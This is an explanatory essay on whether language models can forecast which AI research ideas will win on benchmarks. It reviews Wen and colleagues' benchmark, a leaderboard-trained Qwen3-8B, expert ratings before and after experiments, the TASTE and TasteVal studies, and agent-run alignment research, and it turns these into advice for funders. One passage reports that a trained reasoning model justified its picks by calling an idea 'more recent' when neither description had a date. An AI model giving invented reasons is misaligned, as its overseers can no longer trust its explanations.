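A small version of choosing between research approaches is to predict, given a goal and descriptions of two ideas, which idea will score higher on a set of benchmarks. A team that compares its new training method with an older one usually has an answer within months. AI conferences publish enough of these comparisons for an organiser to test someone's judgement on hundreds of questions.

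### Pairs from conference papers

In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025), Wen, Si and colleagues built the first benchmark for this task. They used a language model to extract ideas and results from papers on language, vision, robotics and general machine learning. A typical question is which of two ways of jailbreaking a model (getting it to break its own rules) succeeds more often. Both ideas come from the same paper, because different papers may have used different data or settings. The winner is the idea that did better on more of the paper's benchmarks. Wen and colleagues dropped ties and any pair compared on fewer than three benchmarks.

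Sixteen students checked the pairs against the original papers. They found errors in 11% of a sample in the first round of cross-checking and in 2.5% in the fourth. This left 1,585 test pairs. Each included at least one idea published after 1 June 2024, when the training data of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 ended, so the model couldn't have memorized the result.

Wen and colleagues then trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 older pairs and gave it a tool that searches for related papers and summarises them. For comparison, they tested 25 language processing researchers, five for each of five topics, on 45 pairs. The researchers spent an average of nine minutes on each pair, and about two-thirds had published on their topic.

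| Who predicted | Pairs | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote of five experts | 45 | 48.9% (22) |
| Best expert on each topic, chosen afterwards | 45 | 60.0% (27) |
| Trained GPT-4.1 with paper search | 45 | 64.4% (29) |
| The same system on the full test set | 1,585 | 77% |
| The same system on unpublished ideas | 33 | 63.6% (21) |

### What 45 pairs can show

The system beat the experts' majority vote by seven pairs. With *n* pairs and a share *p* correct, the standard error is

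$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}=\sqrt{\frac{0.644\times0.356}{45}}\approx 0.071$$

or about 7 percentage points. The system's true accuracy on pairs like these could therefore be anywhere from about 50% to 78%, and the experts' from 34% to 64%. How convincing the gap is depends on whether they got the same pairs wrong. If the system was right wherever the experts were right, plus seven more times, two equally good predictors would differ that much less than 2% of the time. If their mistakes were unrelated, it would happen about 21% of the time. The published totals fit either case.

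The best experts' 60% is not a sign of individual skill. If five people answered nine questions by tossing coins, the highest scorer would get about 69% right on average. The experts' answers were somewhat alike. They agreed with their own group's majority 75% of the time, compared with 69% for five coin-tossers. This similarity lowers the top score expected from chance, but the results still don't show that any expert could tell the better idea from the worse.

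The 45 pairs may have been unusually hard. Wen and colleagues call them a "challenging" subset, and their system did worse on them than on the full set, by a margin that would rarely arise by chance. The experts might have done better on ordinary pairs, so their 48.9% isn't comparable to the system's 77% on the full set.

The untrained models are probably better at predicting results than their reported scores suggest. Wen and colleagues report that models such as o3 did "no better than random guessing", and that GPT-4.1 got about 52% of the full set right. But they asked every question twice, swapping the order of the ideas, and counted contradictory answers as wrong, so a model that guessed at random each time would score 25%. If GPT-4.1 gave consistent answers on 70% of the pairs, for example, it was right on about three-quarters of those. The experts answered each question only once,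 so the rule also made the comparison slightly harder for the trained system.

### Published results and yes-or-no answers

Authors tend to publish a new method when it beats the old one, and they have usually spent longer tuning the new one. A predictor could exploit this by always picking the newer idea. Wen and colleagues found that their system was about equally accurate whether the newer or the older idea had won. Adding a famous laboratory's name to the losing idea didn't mislead it either. They also had a language model suggest other shortcuts, such as preferring more specialised ideas, and tested 289 of them. On average, the system got 81% of pairs right when the shortcut pointed to the winner and 69% when it didn't. It uses some of these features but doesn't depend on any one of them.

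The checks can't correct the published results. If researchers tuned their own method for a month and its rival for a day, the correct answer to the test question is still the result they published. Most ideas that failed outright never appear in the published results.

The 33 unpublished pairs avoid this problem. Other researchers had spent an average of 103 hours carrying out each of 35 new ideas, about half of them written by experts and half by a language model. Wen and colleagues paired each idea with the baseline it was meant to beat. The system got 21 right. Random guessing would do at least that well about 8% of the time, so this is encouraging but weak evidence. The score should also be compared with that from always betting on the baseline, which would do well if most new ideas fail.

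The experts gave only a yes-or-no answer and a written reason, so a slight leaning counted as much in the majority vote as certainty, and nobody can compute a Brier score from the votes. The system's advice on hard pairs is useful to a funder only if heavily discounted. Treating each answer on the 45 pairs as certain gives a Brier score of 0.36, worse than the 0.25 for always saying 50%. Treating each as 64% likely to be right gives 0.23.

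### A smaller model trained on leaderboards

Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, got similar accuracy from a far smaller model. They collected 11,488 pairs of ideas from 724 language-processing leaderboards on Papers with Code, a website that ranked methods on public benchmarks and shut down soon afterwards. They kept 869 pairs for testing. Each question was about which idea did better on a single benchmark, rather than on a majority of several. They trained Alibaba's Qwen3-8B in two main ways, to name the winner directly or to write out its reasoning first. They used the same strict rule about contradictory answers.

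| Test | Qwen3-8B, answer only | Qwen3-8B, with reasoning | GPT-5, untrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out language pairs | 77.1% | 71.4% | 61.1% |
| Other fields, such as speech and chemistry | 45.7% | 49.1% | 46.0% |
| Pairs supplied by Wen and colleagues | 63.4% | 67.5% | |

Before training, Qwen3-8B scored between 20% and 25% on the first test, so training clearly helped. But the first row is not really a forecast, because Mule and colleagues split the ideas so that the training and test sets covered the same years. Training on other results from 2022 gives a model a lot of information about what was working that year. Wen and colleagues' pairs are a better check. The best version scored 67.5% on them, well above chance but below the 77% that their own system scored on a slightly different version of the set.

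The test also left out the closest pairs. Mule and colleagues kept only pairs whose scores differed by roughly one, two or three standard deviations of the results on that leaderboard, with a minimum of 0.8 standard deviations. The answer-only model was right on 71% of the pairs in the group with the smallest gap and about 85% in the other two groups. A funder choosing between two serious proposals will often face a smaller gap than any of these. The leaderboards also compare results from different papers, so the winner may have scored higher because it used a bigger model or more data, rather than because the idea was better.

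Outside language processing, the trained models lost most of their advantage. Random guesses that never contradicted each other would score 50%, so scores of 46–49% are poor, though the scoring rule makes it hard to say how poor.

The reasoning version in the table did best on both unfamiliar tests, but its explanations were sometimes worthless. It gradually learned to write less, and it often justified its choice by calling one idea "more recent" when neither description had a date. An organiser therefore can't treat a model's good record as evidence that its reasons are sound. Another version, trained differently, kept its reasoning coherent and was almost as accurate.

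### Ratings before and after the experiment

Funders usually ask experts to rate proposals for novelty, promise or overall quality, which is a looser judgment than a prediction about a benchmark. Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation-Execution Gap*, tested such ratings by having 43 researchers carry out randomly assigned ideas, some written by experts and some by a language model. Reviewers scored the ideas beforehand, and reviewers then scored the finished work. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) gives the average changes in score.

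| Rating | AI ideas | Experts' ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | −1.05 | −0.01 |
| Excitement | −1.76 | +0.08 |
| Effectiveness | −1.88 | −0.05 |
| Overall | −1.98 | −0.63 |

Before the experiments, reviewers rated the AI ideas as more effective than the human ones, at 6.00 against 4.83. After the experiments, the AI ideas scored 4.13 and the human ideas 4.78, a difference that could be due to chance. Reviewers had overrated the AI ideas but not, on average, the human ones. They may still have misjudged individual human ideas, since overrating some and underrating others could leave the average unchanged.

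The reviewers also had to speculate about results before the experiments, while afterwards they had the results and more details to criticise. That could lower all the scores, but it doesn't easily explain why one group's fell so much further. A more likely explanation is that a language model can write a persuasive proposal for an idea that doesn't work. The models in this study are now old, and newer ones may have better ideas but may also be more persuasive.

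### Agreement with safety researchers

Many questions in AI safety have no benchmark to settle them, so *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measures how well models predict the preferences of experienced safety researchers. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 research proposals in answer to 45 questions. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience scored the proposals from 1 to 5, with four researchers assigned to each question. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores, a procedure that Baig and colleagues compare to IDEA.

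The researchers hardly agreed at first. When one preferred proposal A to proposal B, a researcher from the other pair shared that preference 53% of the time before the discussions and 49% after. Agreement rose only for judgements that a researcher marked as "strong" in confidence, from 59% to 68%, and these made up less than a fifth of the total. Discussion therefore seems to have helped only people who ended up sure of their view, though it may also have changed who felt sure.

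For the final test, Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs on which one researcher was strongly confident and had scored the proposals at least two points apart. They estimate that other researchers would agree with 77% of these labels. On the pairs where one other researcher had rated both proposals, agreement was 83%. The second opinion played no part in choosing the pairs, so these estimates are fair, but they apply only to the clearest cases.

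Baig and colleagues tested 19 models. The best, Claude Fable 5, agreed with 60% of the labels, and the worst with about 41%, each with a margin of roughly ten points either way. If all 19 had guessed independently, the luckiest would have scored about 60%. Fable 5's result may still reflect more than luck, since its score rose from 48% to 60% as it spent more effort on its answers, and rose similarly when it scored one proposal at a time. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the best models on general tests of AI agents.

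Part of the models' difficulty is specific to this test. Fable 5 agreed with 60% of the labels overall and 69% when the two proposals answered different questions, which implies only about 23% agreement on the 18 pairs that answered the same question. Baig and colleagues found that models put too much weight on how well a proposal answered the question, which the researchers were told to ignore. When they removed the question, the models improved by 17 points on the same-question pairs.

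In the comments on *TASTE* on the forum LessWrong, a reader objected that the researchers had discussed their judgements while the models had not. A co-author accepted that it would be fairer to say the models did worse than pairs of researchers who had discussed their judgements. Another reader calculated that the researchers had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, too little to form a considered view.

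A high score on this test would show only that a model agrees with experts, because nobody carried out the proposals to see whether the experts were right. If the experts share a mistaken preference, a model can score well by copying it. In Wen and colleagues' study, experts agreed with one another slightly more often than chance but were right no more often than chance. A language model also generated all the proposals, and reviewers in Si and colleagues' study had overrated such ideas. *TastyBench* used a different substitute for success, the speed at which papers gain citations, but that partly measures popularity.

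The recorded discussions may be more useful than the labels. Baig and colleagues sorted the disagreements by cause:

| Cause of disagreement | Share |
|---|---|
| Different expectations about what would work | 23% |
| Different weight on importance, tractability or novelty | 21% |
| One researcher had misread the proposal | 17% |
| One researcher didn't know of earlier work | 9% |
| The text confused both researchers | 6% |
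| Unclear how far a proposal should answer its question | 5% |
| Other | 19% |

About a third of the disagreements came from misreading, confusing text or missing background. An organiser can reduce these with clearer proposals and a short literature review. Disagreements about what would work are worth turning into forecasts. Experiments won't settle the differences in weighting, because those are about values.

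### AI agents that can try their ideas

An AI agent can do well at research without being good at predicting results if it can test many ideas. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Anthropic, August 2026), Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues had agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 try to reduce ten measurable failures, such as deception and sycophancy, in small open models. Each agent searched the literature, proposed a method, trained the model for about half an hour on one chip, checked the benchmark scores and tried again. It wasn't allowed to copy good behaviour from a stronger model. The agents' best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers.

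This result measures success, which TASTE can't do, but it is little evidence of foresight. If one idea in twenty works well, an agent that tests forty ideas picked at random has an 87% chance of finding at least one that does. A researcher who can put forward only one idea would need excellent judgement to have the same chance.

*TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) comes closer to isolating judgement by limiting the computing budget. The model or person being tested designs a series of experiments on a fixed problem, and the same coding agent runs them for everybody, so programming skill doesn't affect the result. The score is how much less computing a participant needs to match the best expert attempt. Across eight tasks and 24 experts, the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), meaning it needed less than half as much computing as the experts. Models have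 therefore become much better at choosing the next experiment after seeing the last one, even though they did badly on TASTE in August. But a funder can't run a $100 million training run forty times, or look at the first result before choosing the second, so decisions about larger experiments depend more on predictions made in advance.

### From two ideas to a whole approach

Models probably get worse at comparing ideas the further those ideas are in time from their training data. Wen and colleagues also trained GPT-3.5 Turbo, whose knowledge ended in September 2021, nearly three years before their test period began. It scored 54%, compared with 77% for GPT-4.1. They suspect that its weaker reasoning and older knowledge both contributed. If older knowledge explains even half of the gap, a model trained on today's papers will be a poor judge of designs from 2030. The drop outside language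 processing suggests that models also have trouble with unfamiliar material, which includes any really new approach.

A correct prediction about two ideas can also mislead someone choosing between research approaches. In 2021, a judge could have correctly predicted that the state-space models of the time would perform worse than a Transformer on most language tasks. But a funder choosing between the two approaches needed to know how quickly state-space models would improve. Wen and colleagues compare pairs of fixed ideas, whereas a research approach consists of many ideas, and its proponents replace the ones that fail.

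The predictions apply best to the first stage of the chain described earlier, in which a new design had a 35% chance of beating a matched Transformer at small scale and a 13% chance of passing all three stages. Suppose a model that is 77% accurate for both winners and losers predicts that the design will win the small comparison. The odds of winning rise by a factor of 0.77/0.23, or 3.3, which raises the chance of passing the first stage to 64% and of passing all three to about 25%. With the 63.6% accuracy that Wen and colleagues found for unpublished ideas, the chance of passing all three rises only to 19%. Either result could change which designs a funder tests first, but neither would justify paying for a full-scale run without first running the small comparison.

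### A model as an extra panel member

A language model has no financial stake in the answer, though its developer does. An organiser needs about a hundred pairs of ideas to tell an expert who is right 60% of the time from one who is guessing, and at nine minutes a pair that would take the expert fifteen hours. A model can build a longer record by judging a thousand pairs, and the organiser can use the outcomes to turn its answers into calibrated probabilities. AI systems have also matched professional forecasters on general questions.

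Polling several copies of one model helps less than polling several experts if the copies make the same mistakes. If five people are each right 60% of the time and make unrelated mistakes, their majority is right 68% of the time. The majority of five copies that make the same mistakes is still right only 60% of the time. Models from different companies may also share errors, because they were trained on many of the same papers. Before giving each model a vote, an organiser should measure how often the models make the same mistakes on pairs where the better idea is already known.

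In TASTE, swapping the order of two proposals changed some models' probabilities by up to 25 percentage points, so the organiser should ask in both orders and average the answers. A neutral writer should describe the proposals, because reviewers have overrated well-written AI ideas. Nearly all the models are built on attention, so they may favour it over its rivals. The organiser could test for this with matched pairs whose results are known, half of them won by recurrence.

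Human experts should write down their own forecasts before they see the model's, or they may anchor on it. The model's forecast can then be useful even when it is wrong. If the trained system gives a design a 30% chance of working better and its proponent gives it 80%, the proponent has to explain what the published record leaves out, such as an unpublished experiment. The proponent may not be able to get a similar explanation from the system, because the version that Wen and colleagues found most accurate gives no reasons.
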